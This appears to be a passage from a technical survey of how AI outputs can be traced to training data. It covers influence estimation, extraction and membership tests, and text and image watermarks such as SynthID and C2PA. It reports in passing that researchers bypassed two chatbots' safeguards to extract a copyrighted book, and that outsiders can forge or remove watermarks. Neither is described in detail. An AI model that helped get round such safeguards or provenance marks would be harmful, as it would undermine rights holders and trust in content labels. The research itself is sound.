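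Theory doesn't reliably predict which of these methods will work. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), who introduced D-TRAK in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, found that design choices with no theoretical justification beat earlier methods by a large margin. An operator therefore has to test a method on the relevant kind of model and can't rely on the method's derivation.

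### Text: finding a fact or changing a prediction

Chang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on 365 million passages from the web. They then searched those passages for the sources of about 5,400 facts, using three methods: BM25, an embedding search called Gecko, and TrackStar, their own gradient method. An automatic checker judged whether each retrieved passage stated the fact. To measure a retrieved passage's effect on the model, the researchers trained the model on it for one more step and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed.

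| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that a reader could use to verify the answer, but TrackStar's passages had more than twice the effect on the model. In another test, on sentences from Wikipedia, those known to state the fact raised the probability by only 0.52 points on average, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar chose.

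Some of the influential passages seem to have helped the model guess correctly. When it correctly completed a sentence saying that Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor with the first name Alemayehu. That passage doesn't mention Shumye, but it could have strengthened a link between the name and Ethiopia. Other results were noise. For the fact that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, the top passage was an announcement for a gaming podcast.

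The extra training step shows what the finished model would still learn from a passage, which isn't the same as what the model originally learned from it. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model may learn very common facts early, after which passages stating them produce only small gradients. Such a passage could get a low score even though it, or others like it, taught the model the fact. However, TrackStar's results moved closer to the passages stating the facts as models grew larger and trained for longer.

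Success in a small test is also weak evidence that a method will work in a full search. TRAK did reasonably well at picking the right sentence from about 300 candidates, with an average reciprocal rank of 0.401 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 19.6 million candidates, its score fell to 0.001.

To test DABGO, Berdoz and colleagues trained small language models on Wikipedia abstracts and on literary texts, then had them generate new sentences. They used nearly the same extra training step, but counted any change in the probability of the generated text, up or down. On Wikipedia, the single text that BM25 ranked first changed the probability by 159%, DABGO's by 134% and TrackStar's by 4%. With three or more texts, DABGO overtook BM25. With 20 literary texts, DABGO's choices changed the probability by 471% and Gecko's by 259%.

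This measure favours DABGO, which also works by giving the model a little extra training and looking for large changes. Berdoz and colleagues therefore also removed each method's top texts and retrained the model from scratch. Removing DABGO's choices did the most harm, but they tried this for only four generated texts. TrackStar also ran without its adjustment for the type of question, an adjustment that had improved its results in the earlier study.

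This suggests that word overlap can be a good guide to influence when an output repeats distinctive names and phrases. It is less useful for tracing style, which may come from many texts that share few words with the output.

### Objections and replies

The oldest objection is that the estimates are unreliable for deep networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that they were fairly accurate for small, shallow networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones. Their accuracy also depended on the training settings and the test image.

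Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the estimates are accurate answers to a different question. They traced the mismatch with retraining to five causes, three of which accounted for most of it:

- Retraining normally starts from random weights, while the formula describes small movements away from the finished ones.
- In practice, researchers add a term called damping, which makes it possible to invert the Hessian but also holds the weights near their current values.
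- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so part of the change after retraining comes from longer training and has nothing to do with the removed item.

The other two causes, the straight-line approximation and numerical error, were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues then worked out what the formula does estimate. With θˢ for the finished weights, it describes what happens when one minimises

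(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) + ε·L(z, θ) + (λ/2)·‖θ − θˢ‖²

Dᵢ measures how far the model's prediction for item i has moved from the finished model's prediction, and λ sets the damping. With a negative ε, the procedure makes the model worse at z while keeping its weights and other predictions close to what they were. In the resulting formula, (G + λI)⁻¹ replaces H⁻¹, where G is an approximation of the Hessian with no negative curvature. Later work has adopted this interpretation. *Steering by Influence* (2026) calls the damped formula exact for this different object, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents it as a way around the original formula's poor performance in practice.

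Under this reply, the mathematics holds, but users can claim less. If the illustrator's drawing gets a low score, removing what the finished model specifically learned from it could have little effect on the harbour picture, but a model trained from the start without the drawing might still have developed differently. Grosse and colleagues accept this limit and expect their estimates to miss large reorganizations during training. They checked that EK-FAC matches the quantity Bae and colleagues describe, but not how well that quantity reflects the training process. MAGIC answers the original objection better because it follows the actual training run and Ilyas and Engstrom compared it with real retraining.

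Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions did poorly on language models in most settings. They blame errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the definition of influence functions, because a change in the weights need not change the model's behaviour. MAGIC's result on Gemma-2B answers the first two points, at least for fine-tuning, because the method needs neither an approximate Hessian nor convergence. It only partly resolves the third, because MAGIC predicts the loss on a given text, which can change without changing the words the model would generate.

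Another problem is that models are trained in several stages, and an influence score may cover only one of them. The shutdown answer came from a fine-tuned assistant, but Grosse and colleagues computed influence for a model that had only gone through pretraining, the main stage. Their scores couldn't reflect the influence of any fine-tuning conversation, even one that had taught the assistant to answer that way. They describe combining the stages as future work. MAGIC's approach could in principle cover consecutive stages, but its language experiments covered only fine-tuning, as did GUDA's style test. For now, a score for a chatbot's output should be labeled with the stage it covers.

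The LDS can also be criticized for removing many items at once. Georgiev and colleagues removed half the data, and even 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images. A method can predict the combined effect of removing many images well without being right about any one of them. Researchers usually remove so many because the effect of one image tends to disappear in the random variation between training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom eliminated that variation by fixing every random choice, and their predictions were best for the smallest removals. This makes it more plausible that their scores are right for single items, although they didn't report a test of single removals.

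Interchangeable sources would each get little or no credit even from a perfect estimate of the effect of removing one source.

### Using influence scores with similarity matches

An influence score is most useful when several candidates are about equally similar to the output. If three drawings all have similarity scores of about 0.91 against a generated image of a harbour, an influence estimate may show that one of them had far more effect on the model than the others. But it can't distinguish exact copies unless it follows the training run, as MAGIC does. Identical files have identical gradients, so a method that uses only the finished weights gives them identical scores.

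Agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence when they aren't independent. In the Sony AI study, unlearning scores had a correlation of 0.47 with similarity scores from the audio encoder CLAP. But Choi and colleagues had chosen their settings partly because the top-scoring tracks were similar according to CLAP, so some agreement was expected.

Any score also needs to be compared with scores for random items. In the DABGO experiments, a single random text changed the probability of a generated text by 1.6% for the Wikipedia model and 42.9% for the literary one. A 40% change would therefore be unusual for the Wikipedia model but not for the literary one.

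Similarity search and influence estimation disagree if the closest match has no more estimated influence than random items do, or if the most influential items look nothing like the output. This disagreement counts as a finding only if the estimate covers the right model and training stage, and the estimation method has closely matched the results of retraining on a similar model. Otherwise the influence result is inconclusive, and a low score is no reason to dismiss the match.

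| Similarity | Estimated influence | What it suggests | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The item is a strong candidate for a source | Retrain without it, if affordable |
| High | Like random items | The results disagree: the model may have learned the same features elsewhere, or from other copies | Group the copies and near-copies and estimate their joint effect |
| Low | High | The results disagree: the item may have shaped style or general associations, or the score may be noise | Read or view the item, and repeat the estimate with another trained model or method |
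| Low | Like random items | Nothing points to this item | Test larger groups, such as a style or genre |

When the results disagree, the investigator should report both and name the method behind each. Averaging them into one score would hide the disagreement, because a drawing with high similarity and no measurable influence could get the same score as one with moderate amounts of both.

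## Testing for memorization and for presence in the training data

When an output copies a long passage or a whole picture, an investigator can test the model for that item directly instead of estimating influence. The available tests answer different questions, which are easy to confuse:

1. Can the model reproduce the item?
2. Was the item in the training data?
3. Did this particular copy of the item cause the reproduction?

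Suppose a chatbot recites part of a famous speech that a historian has posted on her website. If the chatbot didn't look the speech up, it can reproduce that part from memory, and the speech was very probably in its training data. But newspapers and archives carry the same words, so the recitation doesn't show that the developer collected the historian's page, let alone that the chatbot needed that page to be able to recite the speech.

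Extraction means getting a model to reproduce an item it has memorized. Cooper (2026) points out in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that a model can memorize text that nobody manages to extract. A failed attempt at extraction is therefore no evidence that the item was missing from the training data.

### Extraction tests

The usual test for text takes a passage of 100 tokens that was, or may have been, in the training data. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens, called the prefix, and checks whether it continues with the other 50, the suffix. In the simplest version the model always picks the likeliest next token, so the result is a plain yes or no. But because of the randomness in ordinary generation, the same prompt may produce the suffix on one try and something else on the next. A more informative version calculates the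 probability of the exact suffix:

p = P(s₁ | prefix) × P(s₂ | prefix, s₁) × … × P(s₅₀ | prefix, s₁, …, s₄₉)

Each factor is the probability of one token of the suffix, given everything before it. There are 50 factors, so small differences in them have a large effect on the product.

| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 | Average tries per success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 13 |
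| 0.90 | 0.5% | 194 |
| 0.87 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 0.50 | 0.00000000000009% | about 10¹⁵ |

A model that gives each correct token a 50% probability is predicting the text very well, but would almost never produce the whole suffix. To have an 8% chance of producing it, the model has to give each correct token a probability close to 100%.

The tester can find p without generating any text, because one pass of the 100 tokens through the model gives the probability of each token. Anyone can compute these probabilities for an open-weight model, but companies typically don't reveal them for their chatbots.

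### Comparison with unseen text

A model can also continue a text correctly because the wording is predictable, or because the prompt gave it away. To rule this out, the tester runs the same procedure on similar text that the model can't have seen. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) give a deliberately extreme example. They asked a version of OLMo 2 32B, one of Ai2's open models, to repeat passages word for word. It succeeded with 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages from after its training ended, so the high success rate on training data isn't evidence of memorization.

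They then ran the standard test on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the model's training data and 5,000 from articles dated 2024, after its training cut-off. They used the 2024 passages to estimate how often the test gives a false positive.

| Length of suffix | Training passages reproduced | Estimated false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

With a match threshold of ten tokens, about a quarter of the apparent extractions could be predictable text rather than memorized text. With a threshold of 50 tokens, only one of the later passages matched, and its text turned out to have been in the training data. Researchers in this field usually require at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

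Unseen passages can also show how high a probability has to be. The tester calculates p for N unseen passages and for the passage in question, then works out

(1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

A small result means that unseen text rarely scores that high. With 5,000 unseen passages, a passage that beats them all gets a result of 1/5,001, or 0.02%. To keep the false positive rate at 0.1%, a passage has to beat the fifth-highest unseen score. For OLMo 2, that score was 0.95 for ten-token suffixes but about 9 in a million for 50-token suffixes. A probability of 1% would therefore be strong evidence with a 50-token suffix but no evidence with a ten-token one.

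This rate applies to each passage, so false positives add up as they do in a similarity search, with about ten for every 10,000 unseen passages. The guarantee also fails if the unseen passages differ from the others in a way that makes them harder to predict.

The choice of test can completely change a study's main result. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, another paper from 2026, reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. According to Cooper, the researchers prompted each model with detailed summaries of short excerpts, generated 100 texts per summary, and counted every run of five or more words that also appeared anywhere in the book. A book of 300 excerpts would yield 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book.

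Cooper objects that such short runs can easily match by chance and that the summaries can supply the wording. The researchers discarded five-word runs that appeared in the prompt, but a model could still reassemble a phrase from words scattered through the summary. They didn't run the procedure on books the models had never seen, so nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% comes from memorization. Cooper accepts the researchers' longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as genuine extraction.

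### Books in language models

Cooper also co-wrote the main studies that measure memorization book by book. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that some developers used for training. They started a new 100-token passage every ten characters, so the test covered each part of a book many times. They measured how much of each book lay within suffixes with a probability of at least 0.1%.

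Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorized about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* by this measure, but under 0.4% of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*. It had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the whole collection, so an average like this can hide a book that the model has memorized almost completely. Starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D" and adding only the chapter headings, the researchers got the model to write out a nearly exact copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

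The result also depends on how much of the text the tester supplies. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Longer prefixes didn't produce false positives for a novel published after the model's training, where the test found nothing at any prefix length except the copyright notice.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues replaced the fixed 0.1% threshold with one based on a later book by the same author. For *The Da Vinci Code*, they used Dan Brown's 2025 novel *The Secret of Secrets*. The model gave passages from the new novel such low probabilities that passages from *The Da Vinci Code* could count as memorized even if their own probabilities were extremely small, and 68.5% of the book did. However, only 12.3% of the book was in passages that the model would almost certainly produce within 100,000 tries.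 The highest threshold for any of their books was 10⁻²¹, and at a thousand tries per second, a passage with that probability would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to produce.

A tester of commercial chatbots usually has only the outputs to work with. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these chatbots in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows their best single runs for the first *Harry Potter* book.

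| Model | Share of the book extracted | Longest passage, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request, but the researchers had to bypass the other two models' safeguards. The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, and its 4.0% may reflect the refusal more than what it had memorized. Most runs on other books yielded 10% or less. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, and none of the models could continue even its opening.

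Some of the outputs followed a book's plot without copying its text. When asked to continue *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote a scene with the same characters and events in different words. The researchers counted none of it as extraction. A reader would recognize the book, but the model could have learned the plot from summaries or fan sites.

Ahmed and colleagues make claims about a whole book only if they extracted nearly all of its text. If a model reproduces one chapter, it trained on that chapter's words, but they may have come from an excerpt, and the other chapters may never have been in its training data.

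### Copied pictures

Pictures need a different test because they have no prefix and two copies rarely match in every pixel. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) developed a test for Stable Diffusion that generates many pictures from one prompt, each from different random noise. If many of the pictures are nearly identical, the model has probably memorized an image.

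For "Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models", researchers generated 500 pictures for each of 350,000 captions, looked for groups of at least ten that were almost the same, and compared these with the training images. They recovered over a hundred near-exact copies from Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, including portraits and company logos. They counted a picture only if it was close to a particular training image, which excluded a recognizable picture of Barack Obama that didn't closely match any one photograph.

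A model is far more likely to memorize images that have near-duplicates in its training data, so the 350,000 captions came from such images. These near-duplicates often make the most easily extracted images the hardest to trace to a single file.

### Counterfactual memorization

None of these tests shows what the model would have done without the item. Counterfactual memorization, a measure that Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues proposed for language models, does this by comparing two groups of models, each trained on a random part of the data:

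mem(x) = average V(x) of models trained with x − average V(x) of models trained without x

V is again a score, for example the probability of x's suffix. Unlike in the leave-one-out effect, x is both the item removed and the item scored, and the formula averages over many models.

In an invented example, models trained with a private letter give its suffix an average probability of 8%, and models trained without it give practically zero. The letter's counterfactual memorization is 8 percentage points. For a page carrying a standard software licence, the averages might be 90% and 89%. The models are far more likely to reproduce the licence than the letter, but the page accounts for only one point because the same licence appears on other pages in the training data.

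This measure comes closest to answering the third question, but it needs many training runs, which rules it out for the largest models. It also describes the average effect of including an item, so it can't show whether the item affected one particular model.

### Membership inference

Membership inference tests only whether an item was in the training data, so the model doesn't have to reproduce it. The strongest tests use the same two groups of models, one trained with the item and one without. In one method, the likelihood-ratio attack, the tester measures how well each model predicts the item, works out the typical range of scores for each group, and checks which range fits the score of the model under investigation. The comparison is fair only if the tester's models resemble that model in everything except whether they were trained on the item, and an outsider can rarely arrange this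 for a commercial system.

Tests that need less computation look only at how well the finished model predicts the item. They have worked poorly on large language models. When Michael Duan and colleagues tested several of them in 2024, most did barely better than guessing. One reason is that a huge training collection is usually used only a few times in training, so any one text has little effect on the model. Another is that text outside the training data can overlap with text in it. A news report may be absent from the training data while most of its sentences appear there in other reports.

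Some tests seemed to do much better because of how researchers had chosen the texts. They often used articles from before the model's training cut-off as members and later articles as non-members, but these groups differ in more than membership. Suppose 60% of the later articles mention a year after the cut-off and none of the earlier ones do. A rule that labels an article a non-member only if it mentions such a year would classify all the earlier articles and 60% of the later ones correctly. With equal numbers of each, it would be right 80% of the time without using the model. Debeshee Das and colleagues showed in 2024 that simple rules of this kind could beat published membership tests on the same test sets.

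Comparisons with unseen text can have the same problem. The Wikipedia articles from 2024 may contain new names that any earlier model would predict poorly. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues acknowledge that matching old and new texts is always a best effort. A difference in dates would be unlikely to explain the reproduction of whole chapters, but it alone could explain a small difference between old and new texts.

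*Data Circuit Breaker* (2026), from the German research centre CISPA, reports that existing membership tests for images also systematically mistake a model's own pictures for training images. A model assigns high likelihood to both, because it learned from the training images and made the others itself. Methods that attribute pictures to a generator often make the opposite mistake and label training images as generated. Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2025), in *Tracing the Roots*, likewise found that typical membership tests fail when generated images are present or when the images being compared come from different kinds of collection.

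If someone finds a harbour picture online, a high membership score could therefore mean that the model either trained on the picture or produced it. CISPA's own method distinguishes the two cases by combining signals from two parts of the generator, and it still worked when the model had produced a near-copy of a training image.

### Verbatim text after removal

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that completes a long text word for word must have had that text in its training data. They removed the text and trained again. They counted a text as present if it shared at least one n-gram, a run of n consecutive tokens, with the training data, so a smaller n makes the definition broader.

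They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.
2. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model 25 of them and checked whether it produced the other 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did this for 151,598 openings.
3. They went through the training data and deleted every 50-token stretch that shared an n-gram with one of these openings.
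4. They trained a new model from scratch on what was left and repeated the test.

With n = 50, the filter deleted only exact copies of the openings, about 0.05% of the training text, and the new models still completed up to 40% of the openings. With n = 5, the filter deleted text that shared even one run of five tokens, which removed nearly a third of the training text. The new models still completed about 1% of the openings, or roughly 1,500 for the model with 1.6 billion parameters.

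The surviving texts show how this happened. One, from a genealogy website, contained questions about where the English Ragsdale family came from and what its crest and coat of arms looked like. Another had the same questions about the Irish McSweeney family. A model can learn the template from texts about other surnames and fill in the one from the prompt. Other survivors included a widely used definition of dyslexia and standard citations for study guides. Liu and colleagues searched the original training data for text similar to a random sample of the survivors and found near-copies every time. After the strictest filtering, more of the survivors were patterns that a model could simply continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case in which a model had creatively composed the missing text.

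In a second experiment, they produced the effect deliberately. They chose texts too recent for the models to have seen, including a news report about the sprinter Noah Lyles and a Google blog post about a quantum chip. They created up to 2,000 damaged versions of each text, for instance by replacing many of the tokens with random ones or by switching letters between upper and lower case. None of the damaged versions shared an n-gram of the chosen length with the original. After a little further training on them, several models could complete the original almost or entirely word for word. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could do this after training on versions with half the tokens replaced.

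Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reject the conclusion that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization. They think a model trained on a near-copy of a text has seen its content, so a completion based on near-copies is ordinary memorization, and a definition of membership that overlooks near-copies is flawed. Liu and colleagues also trace the completions to near-copies and simple patterns, so the two groups disagree mainly about what "in the training data" should mean.

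A better definition doesn't solve the problem for an investigator who wants to name a source document. If a model can complete a text after every exact copy has been removed from its training data, removing one web page would hardly have stopped it. The model may have learned the text from garbled or reformatted copies, which an exact search would miss.

The 40% figure doesn't apply to long passages from novels. Liu and colleagues asked for only 25 tokens, half the usual length, and the openings of web pages are full of standard wording. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) looked for text that a small OLMo model could complete in the same way, and also found many software licences and other boilerplate.

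### Planted strings

An author who suspects that developers will collect her work can plant a random string in it to make the test cleaner. Nobody else has a reason to write the same string, so near-copies and famous quotations are no longer a concern. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), an earlier group led by Nicholas Carlini used such strings, known as canaries, to measure how readily language models memorize secrets.

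Suppose a poet draws 1,000 strings of 12 random letters. She picks one at random, publishes it on her website and keeps the other 999 private. She deposits the list with a third party so that nobody suspects her of choosing the published string afterwards. Once the model is trained, a tester ranks the strings by the probability the model gives each one. If the model never trained on her site, the published string is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks. It would come first one time in 1,000 and reach the top ten one time in 100.

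This test also uses unseen text for comparison, but the random draw ensures that the unseen strings don't differ from the others in date, style or subject. Jie Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that ordinary membership tests can't prove that a model trained on someone's data, because the tester can't reliably know how the model would have behaved without it. They recommended random canaries as one of the sound alternatives.

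If the model's probabilities aren't available, the poet can check whether the model completes the string. There are about 10¹⁷ possible strings of 12 letters, so a correct answer would be almost conclusive evidence that the string was in the training data. A wrong answer would mean little, because the model may have seen the string too few times to memorize it, or the developer may have filtered out text that looked like gibberish.

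Other people may copy the page along with its string. The poet can use a different string on each site where she publishes, which would at least show which version the copies came from. But the method works only for text she marks before the developer collects it, and it shows only that the text was in the training data, not that it influenced any output.

### When reproduction identifies a source

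Reproduction points to a single document when the text is long, rare and available from only one place. Suppose a model gives the 50-token suffix of an unpublished letter a probability of 8%, while a model trained without the letter would give it about 1 in 10¹⁵. The reproduction is then about 10¹⁴ times more likely if the letter was in the training data. It also answers the third question, because the model could not have learned those words from anything else. If the text is a famous speech, the model would be about equally likely to reproduce it with or without any one web page in its training data, so the reproduction is no evidence that the page was in the data.

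Cooper, Lemley and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested Phi 4 on Ta-Nehisi Coates's book *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, was not trained on whole copyrighted books. It still reproduced a few passages from the book, but these were quotations from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. A search of the book alone would have matched those outputs to Coates.

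| What the model reproduces | What this supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A long, unusual text that existed in one place | The model trained on that document | Whether the document influenced other outputs |
| A long, little-quoted passage from a published novel | It trained on the words of that passage | Which copy it used, and whether it saw the rest of the book |
| A famous speech or quotation | It trained on the words somewhere | Which of many documents it learned them from |
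| A licence or web template | It learned the standard wording | Whether this version was ever in the data |
| A numbered list or simple pattern | It can continue the pattern | Whether the text was in the data at all |

Small errors and variants can sometimes narrow down which copy of a text a model learned from, much as a planted string can. In the *Harry Potter* text produced by Llama 3.1 70B, Ginny calls her mother "Mom", while the Books3 copy has the British "Mum". Meta had trained the model on Books3, so a search of that collection would have returned the British text as the source. The American spelling suggests that the model had also learned from another edition, though it may just have produced the more common spelling.

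## Watermarks, source tags and records kept during generation

A planted string is good evidence because the poet publishes it before the developer collects data from her site. Developers can prepare in more ways than she can, by marking every output, marking or labeling the training data, or logging the documents a model receives when it answers. The diffusion ensemble is another design of this kind. Each method supports a different claim about where an output came from, and none helps with outputs generated before it was in place.

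### A watermark made of favoured words

An output watermark is a hidden pattern that the operator's software adds during generation. It supports the claim that a particular system made the output. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a scheme for text that works as follows:

1. Before each new token, a program puts the previous token through a hash function and uses the result to divide the vocabulary at random into favoured and unfavoured tokens. If the hash also uses a secret key, outsiders can't reproduce the division.
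2. The program adds a fixed bonus to the model's score for every favoured token.
3. It converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token in the usual way.

A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of a favoured token against an unfavoured one by about 7.4. If "quay" and "pier" each had a 50% chance and only "quay" is favoured, its probability rises to 88%. But if the model was 99.9% sure of an unfavoured word, that word's probability falls to no less than 99.3%. The watermark therefore has little effect when the model is almost certain of the next word.

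The detector doesn't need the model. It recreates the division at each position, counts the favoured tokens and compares the total with what unmarked text would contain:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens, g is the number of favoured ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is favoured. Suppose a text of 200 tokens contains 130 favoured ones where half are expected. Then

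z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

so the count is 4.2 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) also gives an exact version of the test, based on the binomial distribution. By that calculation, an unmarked text of this length has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of containing 130 or more favoured tokens.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues classify a text as watermarked when z is above 4, which should happen for about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. A platform that checked 10 million human-written posts would therefore wrongly flag about 300. Repetition can raise the false positive rate. If "Obama" happens to be favoured after "Barack", a text that repeats the name 20 times gains 20 favoured tokens from one chance pairing, so a detector should count each repeated phrase only once.

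The researchers used a small model to generate 200-token texts, which contained about 160 favoured tokens on average. The detector identified 98.4% of these texts. It mostly missed passages in which the model had little choice of words, typically because it was reproducing memorized human writing. The watermark is therefore weakest on memorized text, for which extraction tests give the clearest results.

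People can also remove or forge a watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that, in the strictest version of their scheme, which never uses unfavoured tokens, removing the mark from a long text requires changing at least about a quarter of its tokens. Nikola Jovanović and colleagues reported in 2024 that outsiders could forge or remove the marks of several text schemes with an average success rate of over 80%. A low false positive rate applies only to text written without trying to imitate the watermark, so it doesn't protect against someone who wants a text to look as if a certain model wrote it.

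### SynthID in Claude's text

SynthID is a family of watermarks from Google DeepMind for text, images, video and audio. The text version chooses each token through a knockout tournament instead of giving some tokens a bonus. In a small example, the program draws four candidates for the next token from the model's probabilities, so a likely token can appear more than once. A secret key and the last few tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate in each round. The candidates are compared in pairs, and the one with the higher score advances, with ties broken at random. The winner of the final round becomes the next token in the text.

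When the tournament compares two different words, the winner has a score of 1 three times out of four, because it scores 0 only if both words do. A word in unmarked text has a score of 1 half the time. The detector averages the scores over the whole text and checks whether the average is higher than expected by chance. If the model is almost certain of the next word, all the candidates are the same, so the tournament doesn't raise the score.

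According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the company uses a version of this method for Claude to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its detector estimates how likely it is that Claude was involved in writing a text. A negative result doesn't show that a person wrote the text, because it could have come from another company's model, which would have a different key or method. Short texts, factual passages and code carry a weaker mark because they leave the model fewer free choices.

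A positive result also can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude only to clean up or translate their own drafts could end up with text marked as AI. Anthropic agrees about translations, because Claude chooses every word, but it expects light proofreading to leave too few of Claude's words for the detector to register.

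According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, models launched on or after August 2, 2026 support marking from the start. But only selected users have access to the detector, so most people can't check a text for the mark. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) investigated whether an outsider without the key could at least tell that a Claude model was using a watermark.

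One test had the model write a number and then choose one of four fruits. The key and the preceding tokens decide which fruit the watermark favours, so changing the digits should shift the choice in a consistent way. Ten versions of the test found no such shift in Claude Fable 5.1, a model that Anthropic says it watermarks. Experiments on a small open model showed one way a watermarked model can produce this result. SynthID leaves out the watermark when the preceding tokens have occurred before. If the software also counts tokens in the prompt, and the prompt contains the number, the fruit that follows is not watermarked, although the rest of the answer is.

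Desyatirikov then asked for forty-digit numbers in a form that made the model assemble them itself. On Fable, the probability of the preferred fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit, compared with 7 and 12 points on two Claude models that Anthropic listed as unmarked at the time. However, Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than others. This broke a rule Desyatirikov had set in advance, so the verdict under the plan was "inconclusive". The probability also varied by 59 points on an open model with no watermark.

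By November 8, Anthropic listed the other two models as marked. Desyatirikov's retest then gave the strongest evidence, because one of them had a shift as large as Fable's, without any refusals. An outsider can therefore collect suggestive evidence of a watermark, but failing to find one is weak evidence that there is none.

### SynthID in pictures and sound

For images, SynthID makes small changes to the pixels that people can't see but a detector can. In October 2026, Google opened a standalone website where people can check a file for the mark (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the site covers images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports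 that Apple is to follow. Google says it has marked more than 180 billion items (gen-ai.news, 2026, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*).

The site gives one of two results. "Watermark detected" means that a model using SynthID probably generated or edited the file, so a real photograph with an AI-retouched sky can get the same result as a fully generated image. For video and audio, the site also shows which segments carry the mark. "Watermark not detected" can mean that a person made the file, that the generator doesn't use SynthID, that the file is older than the watermark, or that heavy editing has damaged the signal.

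The site doesn't publish error rates. In a 2025 paper, DeepMind researchers reported a detection rate of 99.72% for a version of the image watermark for outside partners, under the worst alterations they tried and with 0.1% of unmarked images falsely flagged. The next best method had a detection rate of 83.37%.

Even with these rates, the share of positive results that are wrong depends on how common marked pictures are. Suppose a newspaper checks 10,000 pictures, of which 100 carry the mark. It can expect about 100 correct detections and 10 false ones, so about one positive in eleven is wrong. If only ten of the pictures carry the mark, about half of the positives are wrong.

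Correctly detecting a watermark in the harbour picture would show that one of the participating generators made or edited it. It would not show whether the illustrator's drawing influenced the picture, because the generator adds the same kind of watermark to every picture, regardless of its training data.

### Signed metadata

C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, stores a file's history in its metadata. A camera, editing program or image generator records what it did, adds a fingerprint of the file's contents, and signs both with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. Anthropic attaches such a record to images and other supported files that Claude produces.

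The standard also lets a program list the files used to make a new one. If a user had uploaded the illustrator's drawing as a reference, and the generator recorded its inputs this way, the credential could identify the drawing. That would be far better evidence than a similarity score of 0.91. The credential would still omit any pictures used to train the generator.

A valid signature proves who made a statement but not that the statement is true. For example, someone could photograph a generated picture with a camera that signs its files, and the photo would have an authentic credential. As Rijo notes, a screenshot or re-saved copy can also lose its metadata, including the credential, so a missing credential is little evidence of where a file came from.

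OpenAI therefore uses both methods for its images. In a statement quoted by the news site techyes, the company says SynthID "helps preserve a signal when metadata does not survive", while metadata can carry more detail.

### Marks that pass from the training data into outputs

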